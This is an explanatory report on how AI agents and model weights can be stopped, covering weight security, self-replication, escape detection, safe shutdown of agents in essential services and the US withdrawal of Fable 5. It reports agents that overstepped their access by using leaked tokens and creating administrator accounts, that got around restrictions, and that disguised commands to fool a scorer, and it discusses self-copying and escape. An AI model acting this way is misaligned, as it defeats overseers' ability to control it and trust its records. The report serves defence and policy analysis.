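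Products that work by blocking an agent's credentials can also fail if the agent has obtained access the company did not give it. The July agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and created new administrator accounts inside OpenAI. Revoking the credentials OpenAI had issued to the agents would have affected neither the tokens nor the accounts. The company also has to keep the kill switch's own credentials out of the agents' reach, since the secrets they read on 19 July included some belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool.

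Parnes adds that a company must be able to prove afterwards what an agent did. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had disguised actions by making the record show one command while another ran. These were small tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but the same trick could mislead an investigator. A company can guard against it by also recording actions somewhere the agents cannot alter, such as a separate network gateway, and comparing the two records.

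## What can be stopped after model weights have been copied or released?

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could shut down the models involved because it had custody of their weights. If an outsider had held a copy, switching off every machine OpenAI owned would not have stopped that copy from running.

A developer loses sole custody of a model's weights when it publishes them or someone steals them. The file is the same in both cases, and what can still be stopped depends on how many copies exist, who has them and what the copies need to keep running.

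### Recalling a published model

After releasing a model, a developer can delete the download page, withdraw the licence and ask other sites to remove their copies. These steps make the model harder for new users to find, but copies already on people's disks still run, because they don't need to contact the developer. Only the holders can delete those copies, and the developer usually has no list of holders and no way to check whether they have deleted them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, concludes that open-weight models cannot be recalled once released.

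In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked sites to take the files down, but copies had already spread. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

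Even very cooperative holders are unlikely to complete a recall, for the same reason that a hundred copies of an agent are unlikely all to obey a stop. If each of *n* holders independently deletes the model with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

| Holders | Chance that every holder obeys | Average number of copies left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 |
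| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10 |

For an even chance of a complete recall from 1,000 holders, each would have to obey with a probability of about 0.9993.

Independence is a strong assumption. If ten hosting companies held the 1,000 copies, and each independently had a 0.99 probability of deleting all of its copies, the chance of a complete recall would be about 90%. A recall is therefore much easier when a few companies hold all the copies. But if even one holder is certain to refuse, the chance is zero, and a criminal who finds the model useful is likely to be such a holder.

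Stopping most copies prevents most of the harm when the harm grows with the number of copies in use. If 1,000 companies make equal use of a model with a flaw that lets outsiders hijack agents built on it, and 990 of them replace the model, about 99% of the exposure disappears. The same recall achieves much less if the danger is that one person will use the model to help build a weapon, because that person may be among those who keep their copies. It also achieves little if the remaining copies can multiply.

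### Theft as an involuntary release

Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only the weights, computing power, and the model's architecture, the design that determines how its parameters fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

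RAND proposes five security levels for protecting weights, based on the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
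| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that restricts copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND says a system at one of its first four security levels can "likely" thwart the attackers that level is meant to stop, but for SL5, the highest level, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim so. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. Some of the experts it consulted thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

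Large weights are harder to steal because they take longer to transfer. Frontier models take up terabytes, and a connection physically limited to one gigabyte a day would need almost three years to leak a one-terabyte model. The limit would also restrict the developer's work, since a popular commercial service may send out more than a gigabyte a day in ordinary answers. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are practical.

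Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, try to specify how developers could reach the highest security level, SL5. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to do so by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft places the weights in isolated "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. If a transfer between enclaves exceeds the bandwidth limit, staff have to carry the data on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

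The intended user is a company whose models do research internally. An isolated network suits that work better than it suits selling access to millions of people. RAND likewise says that developers need more research before they can serve customers from a system that meets SL5. Until then, a developer that wants the strongest protection for a model may have to keep it off the market.

An agent could also take the weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat. They say many defences against states would also work against such a model, although their draft includes none designed specifically for it. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders. The comparison with an insider looks apt after the July 2026 incident, in which agents took administrator rights inside OpenAI's network.

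### Where developers say they stand

Outsiders can't easily place the leading developers on RAND's scale because, as Thiergart said in a talk called *Security*, the companies' levels are not public. He also said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines. Any such copy makes the weights easier to steal, because a thief needs only the least protected copy.

Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it expects its current measures to keep its weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows its work, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not focus on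 physical security. A broader programme to harden its internal systems has a target date of July 2027.

Anthropic recommends stricter security to the industry than it promises to adopt itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's 2026 safety policy names SL4 in its recommendations for all developers. In the same policy, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. A company that accepts slower research for better security may lose ground to one that does not, but this commercial reason does not make the weights any less exposed to theft.

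OpenAI tightened its controls while developing Astra, which it released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), these controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. These are the right kind of measures, but the list alone doesn't show which attackers they would stop.

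Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a rival could build a similar model by learning how the original was made. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. The rival would still have to pay for training, so this route is open mainly to states and large companies.

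### Agents that copy themselves

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a lasting way, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Five months later, the agents in the attack on Hugging Face still depended on models in OpenAI's custody. An agent running on its own copy of the weights, on machines its developer doesn't control, would not need models in the developer's custody.

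The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divided self-replication into four parts in its 2025 benchmark *RepliBench*: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. When given ten attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies, and the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

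*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that some models, including open-weight ones, could complete the whole process in a controlled setting without human help. This does not establish that an agent would try it unprompted, or that its copies would survive once people started looking for them.

Developers' own rules now give autonomous replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer counts it among the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that cannot delay a release. These changes are easier to defend if other tests identify dangerous agents first, but replication deserves separate attention because it determines whether a failed attempt to stop an agent can be corrected later.

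Once copies can make more copies, their number can recover from a nearly complete shutdown. Suppose defenders remove 990 of 1,000 copies, and the remaining ten double in number every week. After seven weeks there will be more than 1,000 again. At that growth rate, defenders have to remove more than half of the copies each week to reduce their number. A shortage of suitable machines would make this easier by slowing the copying.

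### What a surviving copy needs

Hardware limits where a copied or released model can run. Few homes have the sixteen gaming cards that a trillion-parameter model needs, so a large model will usually run in a data centre, where the operator can switch the machine off. A small model that fits on one card could run in many places, but it is also less capable. For now, the hardest copies to find tend to be these weaker models, though that protection shrinks as small models improve.

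Someone also has to pay to run the copy. At RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, an agent that processes 10 million tokens a day costs up to $50 a day. Vendors reach such prices by keeping their machines busy with many customers. A lone copy on a rented server would probably cost more, since the rent is due even when the agent is idle. An agent without a human backer would have to earn or steal the money. A thief or a hostile state can pay for a copy, which makes it much harder to stop by cutting off funds than one acting alone.

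A copy on hijacked hardware avoids the computing bill but has to stay hidden from the owner. The owner may notice the memory and electricity it uses, or the communication it needs to do anything outside the machine. It could reduce these signs by working slowly or only occasionally, but it would then achieve less. An agent on a willing user's hardware doesn't have to hide from the owner, although the services it contacts may still detect it.

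### The safety case for and against open weights

The harm from releasing a model's weights depends partly on what people could do without them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call the risk that release adds the marginal risk. A model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little risk if closed models and ordinary websites already help with this. To show that release is dangerous, a critic has to identify a threat, compare it with existing risks and defences, and estimate how much worse the open model makes it. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had not done this, and that the evidence was too limited to establish the marginal risk in most areas.

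OpenAI applied a similar test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The resulting model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology only slightly ahead of models that anyone could already download. This test provides better evidence than one run with the model's safeguards in place, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The findings hold only for the training methods and tools available at the time.

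The baseline for such a comparison also changes with each release. If each release adds a small risk, ten releases can each pass the test even though their combined risk would have failed it. A developer can guard against this by also comparing a new model with the situation before any of the earlier releases.

Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, give more weight to irreversibility. A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing it, so when the dangers are uncertain, waiting has value because it leaves both choices open. They suggest releasing models in stages and giving outside researchers controlled access, which would secure some of the benefits of openness before full release. The argument is strongest for the most capable models, and waiting preserves very little when dozens of stronger models are already available.

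Keeping a model's weights closed may also delay access to similar capabilities by only a few months. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If the four-month average lag that Epoch AI estimates for open-weight models held, a downloadable model of similar general ability would appear around January 2027. The lag in hacking could be longer or shorter than the average, and nobody is obliged to publish such a model. But a plan that relies on keeping a capability closed should include work to do in the meantime, such as repairing the software the model can attack.

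The newsletter Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argues that Chinese companies risk spreading dangerous capabilities to criminals and terrorists by releasing model weights, even though Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in July 2026. A pledge by American developers to keep their own weights closed would not resolve this concern, because it would slow the spread only while those developers stayed ahead.

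Defenders benefit from open models too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack. Outside researchers can inspect open weights for faults and test defences without a vendor's permission. Open weights also limit vendors' power over their customers, which is a separate argument from safety. The dispute continues, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered two open letters from the summer of 2026, one stressing the importance of open-weight models and the other calling for control over the pace of AI development.

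Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by building safeguards that survive modification. Ordinary safety training is easy to remove because it mostly teaches a model not to output information it still contains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered material about dangerous biology out of the training data, so the model never learned it. Their models, with about 7 billion parameters, resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and showed no noticeable loss of other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so an agent with a search tool might recover some of the filtered information.

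This approach suits specialised knowledge that most users never need. It is less promising for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and for the planning and persistence that make an agent useful. A filtered model can do less harm after release, but the developer still cannot shut it down.

### Finding and stopping loose copies

A takedown is still worthwhile after the first download because it makes copies harder to get. Hosting companies can probably reduce access the most, since they can switch off a model for all their customers at once. Takedowns help most in the first hours after a theft, when there may be only a few copies and investigators may still be able to trace where the file went. A developer therefore needs to detect the theft and know whom to call before the thief passes the weights on. Once the file is circulating privately, a takedown mainly affects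 people least likely to misuse it.

Companies that rent out computing power can still act after weights have been copied or released, because a large model needs the kind of hardware they provide. They can verify customers' identities, question unusual orders, and suspend a machine when they have evidence that it is running a stolen model or an escaped agent. The models tested in *RepliBench* had trouble with identity checks, so these checks would hinder an agent acting alone. They would be less effective against a person with real documents who rents machines for the agent, and would not stop someone who owns the hardware. Controls built into the chips might cover some of these cases.

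Protecting weights from theft can make it harder to check what a customer is running. To prevent theft, RAND recommends confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted even from the operator of the machine. But it could also prevent a cloud provider from seeing that a customer's model is stolen. The provider would then have to rely on outward signs, such as payments and network traffic.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined how far such outward signs could reveal AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 observable traces, from leaked keys to unexplained purchases of computing power. They rated the feasibility of detecting replication across infrastructure as low with public sources but high with a regulator's access to private data. Public records can show that a new server exists, but the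 cloud provider also knows who pays for it and what it connects to. Independent monitors would therefore gain more from agreements with providers than from better searches of the open internet.

In Bollinger and colleagues' analysis, the most reliable sign of an escaped agent is traffic to the few companies that run frontier models, since the agent has to contact one of them whenever it needs the model to reason. Monitoring this traffic would catch an escaped harness that still depends on a vendor but miss an agent that carries its own weights. The researchers accept that outside signs diminish as agents move from the cloud to local machines. When they wrote in June 2026, they had no confirmed escape to test their methods on, and they do not expect public information alone to reveal one in real time or with high confidence.

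If these measures failed and copies spread around the world, governments would be left with far cruder ones. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who said that stopping an agent in a known building could be trivially easy, examined three options for this case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics; a worldwide internet shutdown; and specialised software or AI that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources.

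Vermeer found none of these options dependable. The electromagnetic pulses would also disable equipment that people need to survive, and another nuclear power might mistake the explosions for an attack. No single authority can turn off the internet, because its networks belong to many owners and can route traffic around a failure. Even a successful shutdown would leave each copy of the AI intact on its disk, able to resume when the connection returned. An AI built to hunt down the escaped one would have to be capable enough to defeat it, and the makers of this second AI might lose control of it too. Vermeer concluded that the lack of an effective global response makes it more urgent to prevent such an escape and to prepare for one.

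## What does a shutdown cost when essential services rely on an agent?

Stopping an agent can harm people who depend on the service it runs. An agent that controls a water network may be balancing pressures and flows, and a person or another system has to take over that work as soon as it stops. Chemical plants and railways had this problem long before AI, and Perez uses both to show why some systems have no simple off-switch.

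### Why a chemical plant has to stop in order

If someone cuts the power to a chemical plant, the cooling may stop while a reaction continues, and the heat can cause the chemical release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order to reach a safe state that engineers defined in advance.

If the operators fail to act, an automatic safety system closes valves once a reading crosses a set limit. Engineers commonly design it so that a loss of power or signal also moves the plant to its safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if that system fails too.

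The equipment still needs people who understand it. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, and the staff blamed a familiar build-up of water in the pipes. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

### Why stopping one train affects the others

A stopped train endangers the train behind it. In 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway told the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and, if no further signal followed, assume there was danger. Today's crews can radio the signaller, or clip a wire across the rails to turn the signals behind them to danger.

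On current trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform so that people can get out safely. Passengers need to know that somebody has received the alert. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

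A train also has to be held in place after it stops. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical systems, following the railway's instructions. That left no engine running to maintain pressure in the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, derailed and killed 47 people.

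Revoking an agent's credentials could have a similar effect on a water network if the agent had been renewing a temporary setting that kept a valve closed. Other agents may also depend on the agent that stops. If an agent that schedules power stations halts, the agents that trade electricity may keep acting on its last schedule. Their designers could apply the railway's rule and have the trading agents pause when they haven't heard from the scheduling agent for a long time, if they can do so safely.

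### What AI does in these services today

Published accounts from the American power industry mostly describe AI that advises staff or handles routine work. New York's utilities use it to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Santee Cooper, a state-owned power company in South Carolina, is working with Google on forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

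More ambitious tools are still being tested. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is trying out Amazon's systems, which could help operators decide where to cut power during a wildfire. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* quotes a PNNL researcher who wants to "augment human oversight", which would leave the decision with the operators. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reports that a model from Argonne and other national laboratories does grid calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, but so far only in demonstration projects. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) describes federal funding for tools that would manage grid operations and support operators in real time, so AI tools may be given more authority.

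Nobody outside the companies can be sure how much authority these systems have now. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, says that the state's utilities use AI but that the extent is not public. In a petition to the state regulator, he asks how much human oversight each system has (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). In September 2026 New York ordered its utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, which officials called one of the first efforts of its kind in the country. The regulators were worried about a "growing dependency" (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, 2026).

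A company can come to depend on AI that only gives advice. If it lays off its control room's forecasters, the control room will struggle without the AI's forecasts, even though the AI never had permission to operate any equipment.

### What a safe state would look like

The chemical plant and the railway both need a defined safe state, an order of steps, trained people and a fallback. An agent in an essential service needs the same things, but the safe state differs between services. The examples below are hypothetical.

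| Service | Work an agent might do | Safe state after it stops | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Match generation to demand | Power stations follow the last approved schedule, and local controls correct small imbalances | Grid operators take over the schedule |
| Water | Set pumps and valves | Pumps hold a tested pressure while reservoirs cover any gap | Crews work the valves by hand |
| Health | Rank patients by urgency | Every patient is still on the list, and treatment under way continues | Nurses rank patients from a printed list |
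| Finance | Approve payments | Each transfer has either finished or not begun | Staff approve urgent payments up to a limit |
| Government | Decide benefit claims | Existing payments continue at the last approved amount | Caseworkers decide urgent claims |

The time available to switch to a fallback also varies by service. A benefits office can leave new claims for a day without much harm. A power grid has to match supply with demand from second to second, so its first fallback has to be automatic, and people can take over only after that.

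Perez suggests a fallback that restores only a defined minimum of service, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. A minimal fallback is much cheaper than a full duplicate of the service, and it gives staff a definite target for rehearsals.

### How dependence builds up

Perez's scenario of an agent that cuts off power to a country's desalination plants is imaginary, but a real shutdown in Israel shows how much a country can depend on such plants. On 29 August 2026, microalgae in the sea forced five of Israel's six coastal desalination plants to close. The country's cyber directorate ruled out an attack, according to Xinhua's *Most Israeli desalination plants shut down due to turbid seawater* (2026). Several neighbourhoods in Jerusalem had long water outages. Most of the plants restarted overnight but had to shut again on the morning of 1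 September.

Letting a backup decay saves a little money every year, but rebuilding it in an emergency may be impossible. Israel gets about 80% of its municipal drinking water from desalination, and its older sources have decayed. By early 2026, about 41% of the country's 1,702 drill holes were inactive, according to The Times of Israel's *New masterplan needed after desalination shutdown underlines dangers of tech overreliance*. A draft plan to restore 600 of them by 2050, as an 80% backup, would cost nearly 4 billion shekels ($1.3 billion). The national water company restored eight in 2024 and six in 2025, and at that rate it would need more than 80 years to restore 600 by itself.

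### When stopping a suspect agent pays

Suppose a water company's agent sets the pumps and valves, and the staff notice commands they cannot explain. If the agent is faulty and they let it run, they expect $50 million of damage. If they stop it, they avoid this damage but certainly pay for an outage. Stopping pays when

*probability of a fault × damage if it keeps running > cost of the outage*

so the probability has to exceed the cost of the outage divided by the damage. The table shows how that threshold changes while the agent's powers stay the same.

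| Situation | Cost of the outage | Stopping pays above | Decision if the staff think a fault is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year: the old control team can take over at once | $2 million | 4% | Stop |
| Five years later: the team has gone | $20 million | 40% | Keep running |
| Five years later: a smaller team rehearses manual operation | $6 million | 12% | Stop |

The evidence is identical in all three rows. A 20% chance of a fault means an expected loss of $10 million, which justifies a $2 million or $6 million outage but not a $20 million one. The company in the middle row has a working off-switch, but its staff could reasonably decide not to use it.

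Growing dependence doesn't always raise the threshold. If the company also gives the agent more equipment to control, the possible damage rises along with the cost of an outage. If both double, the threshold stays the same. The dangerous change is the one in the table, where the agent becomes harder to do without but no more able to cause damage.

A fallback can also reduce the damage from a faulty agent, which makes stopping it slightly less urgent. If $20 million of the $50 million came from an outage the agent would cause, the rehearsed team would cut that part to $6 million. The total damage would then be $36 million and the threshold about 17%, still below the 20% the staff suspect.

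In practice, staff can rarely put a number on their suspicion, and if damage builds up slowly, they may do better to investigate for an hour before stopping the agent. The calculation also adds the company's losses to everyone else's. A company that pays for an outage but only part of the damage the agent causes will want more evidence before stopping it than its customers would.

### When many services share one model

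If ten water companies use ten unrelated control systems, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is practically zero. If all ten run agents on one model, a single fault could affect every company at once, and the chance of that could be as high as 1%, even though the average number of failures is the same.

The simultaneous failure is much worse because neighbouring towns can no longer help one another. Suppose the region has enough water tankers for two towns. If ten towns lose their water, eight go without. A vendor or government that deliberately stopped the model everywhere at once would cause the same shortage. If the fault leaves enough time, the companies could switch to manual operation two towns at a time, so that there are always enough tankers.

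After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every aircraft of that design in American airspace in March 2019. Those already in the air could only complete their "soonest planned landing". Airlines that also owned other types of aircraft could keep flying those, but a water company whose only controller is an agent has no alternative to use when that agent is shut down.

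A second supplier can fill that gap if its system fails for different reasons. Two products with different names may call the same underlying model, and models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. A simple conventional controller may be the better backup because it is unlikely to share a language model's faults, although it wastes some energy. The company also has to practise switching to the backup, because one that has never run the network may fail the first time anyone needs it.

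### Keeping people able to take over

Running one control-room post manually around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works 35. A company that keeps only two experts can manage without its agent for a night but not for a month.

The people who stay also lose practice. Perez notes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process in which they rarely have to intervene, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Even with training and a clear rule, people may not use a stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but a 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation found that they do so only about 3% of the time.

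A rehearsal therefore has to include the decision to stop as well as the manual work. The company could take the agent offline for a shift without warning the control room, and measure how long the staff take to notice, agree on a stop and restore the minimum service. The exercise carries some risk, so it makes sense to start during a quiet period with a small part of the network. Even an imperfect rehearsal shows whether the $6 million in the table is realistic.

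### Stopping in stages

Staff who can only choose between a full stop and no stop will often wait too long. Suppose the company without a fallback can block the agent's riskiest commands for $3 million, which would prevent $40 million of the $50 million in damage. Blocking them is worthwhile once a fault is more than 7.5% likely, compared with 40% for a full stop. A full stop would cost $17 million more than blocking and prevent at most $10 million more in damage, so blocking would be the better choice even if the staff were certain of a fault.

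This depends on the block working. If the agent could get around part of it, as OpenAI's agents repeatedly got around their restrictions in July 2026, the block might prevent only $20 million of the damage. A full stop would then be better if a fault were more than about 57% likely.

A company can also prepare in advance to reverse an agent's actions. Perez proposes holding some transfers before they settle, keeping deleted files recoverable for a time, and storing copies of essential records where the agent can't reach them. The delays have to be selective, because a hospital can't hold every urgent order for an hour. He would also give physical equipment a manual control that anyone present can use without a password.

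### Does existing safety engineering already cover this?

Agents arguably need no new approach here. Plant engineers already assume that any controller can fail, so they give the safety system its own sensors and valves. If an agent orders a dangerous pressure, that system shuts the process down just as it would after a human error. Official guidance takes a similar approach. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners abroad published advice on AI in equipment that runs physical processes, and it relies on human decisions, failsafes and anomaly detection, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

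This works as long as the agent cannot reach the safety system, which is usually software as well. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* lists bypassed safety processes and models that drift over time among the risks of adding AI. Operators may miss both. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they monitor it for security, though he runs a company that sells industrial security.

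Conventional safety systems also handle physical dangers much better than administrative ones. A pressure sensor can trip a valve, but no equivalent sensor detects when an agent wrongly refuses a thousand benefit claims, each for a plausible reason. Banks and government offices would have to set their own limits, such as how far refusals can rise above the usual rate, and decide what happens when the agent crosses one.

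Operators also know less about an agent than earlier operators knew about their machines. An airline doesn't build its aircraft, but its engineers can examine them and challenge the manufacturer. Perez points out that an organisation using a vendor's model cannot inspect it and has to rely on the vendor's account. He also finds that the main American continuity rules for hospitals, power grids and banks cover emergency operation and recovery, but none requires the ability to provide the service without AI. A hospital's recovery plan could therefore satisfy the rules even if nobody there can run triage while the agent is off.

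## Why does the power to shut agents down gather in a few vendors?

A hospital that cannot run triage without its agent depends on everyone who can switch the agent off. If the agent uses one of the most capable models, the model's vendor can usually switch it off, and only a handful of companies sell such models. The government of the country where the vendor is based may also have that power, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

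### From expensive training to a vendor's switch

Training a leading model costs far more than letting one more customer use it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had spent about $490 million training Grok 4. If 1,000 hospitals split the cost of training one such model, each would pay $490,000 instead of the $490 million it would cost to train its own.

A vendor also has little time to earn the money back. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its withdrawal from developers for 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A model that cost as much to train as Grok 4 and also lasted sixteen months would have to bring in about $31 million a month to cover its training alone.

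Training can be much cheaper. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Mozilla.ai's *Sovereign AI* describes a model with 72 billion parameters that the company Covenant trained on a decentralised network in March 2026, though the model was not among the best of its time. Cost is therefore mainly a barrier to competing with the leading developers.

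Serving customers also takes many chips. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. SpaceX owns xAI, so if the report is right, Anthropic rents some of its machines from a competitor, which may be able to shut them off.

High costs limit how many companies train leading models, but the power to stop those models depends on who has the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their best models, partly because it is easier to charge for something customers cannot copy. They sell access as a service, so every request has to reach machines that the vendor or its cloud partner controls.

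A vendor can therefore retire a model for ordinary business reasons. TecAdmin's list of planned retirements, compiled in November 2026, also includes Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, fourteen months after its release. Requests to a retired model usually fail, but Google planned to redirect requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones from 1 December. An agent built on either of the two would keep running, but on a model its owner had neither chosen nor tested.

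Customers find it harder to leave a vendor once they have built their tools around its model. Mozilla.ai makes software that lets a company change models by editing one line of its settings, but the new model may behave differently. Biyani and colleagues found that some models obey stop orders far more reliably than others, so the company would have to repeat its shutdown drills after switching.

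Safety rules add to the concentration. Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target, so RAND's security levels favour a small number of closely monitored copies. Many safeguards also work only if the vendor can see what its customers are doing. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests, and keeps customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate attempts to get around them. It could do neither for a copy on a customer's own machine. It also limits who may use its Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards. Perez notes that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber-defenders, began in April 2026 with roughly fifty organisations.

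### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable and heard no objection.

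On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Concern about unauthorised Chinese access also reportedly influenced the government, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

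Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m. in Washington, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

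Americans could lawfully have kept their access, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models kept working.

A credible threat of penalties was enough for the government to bring this about without technical control over Anthropic's machines, because Anthropic has offices, employees and contracts in the United States. A foreign government could not have used the same threat as easily, even if most of the affected users had been its citizens.

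### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item. Lutnick used them to cover every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

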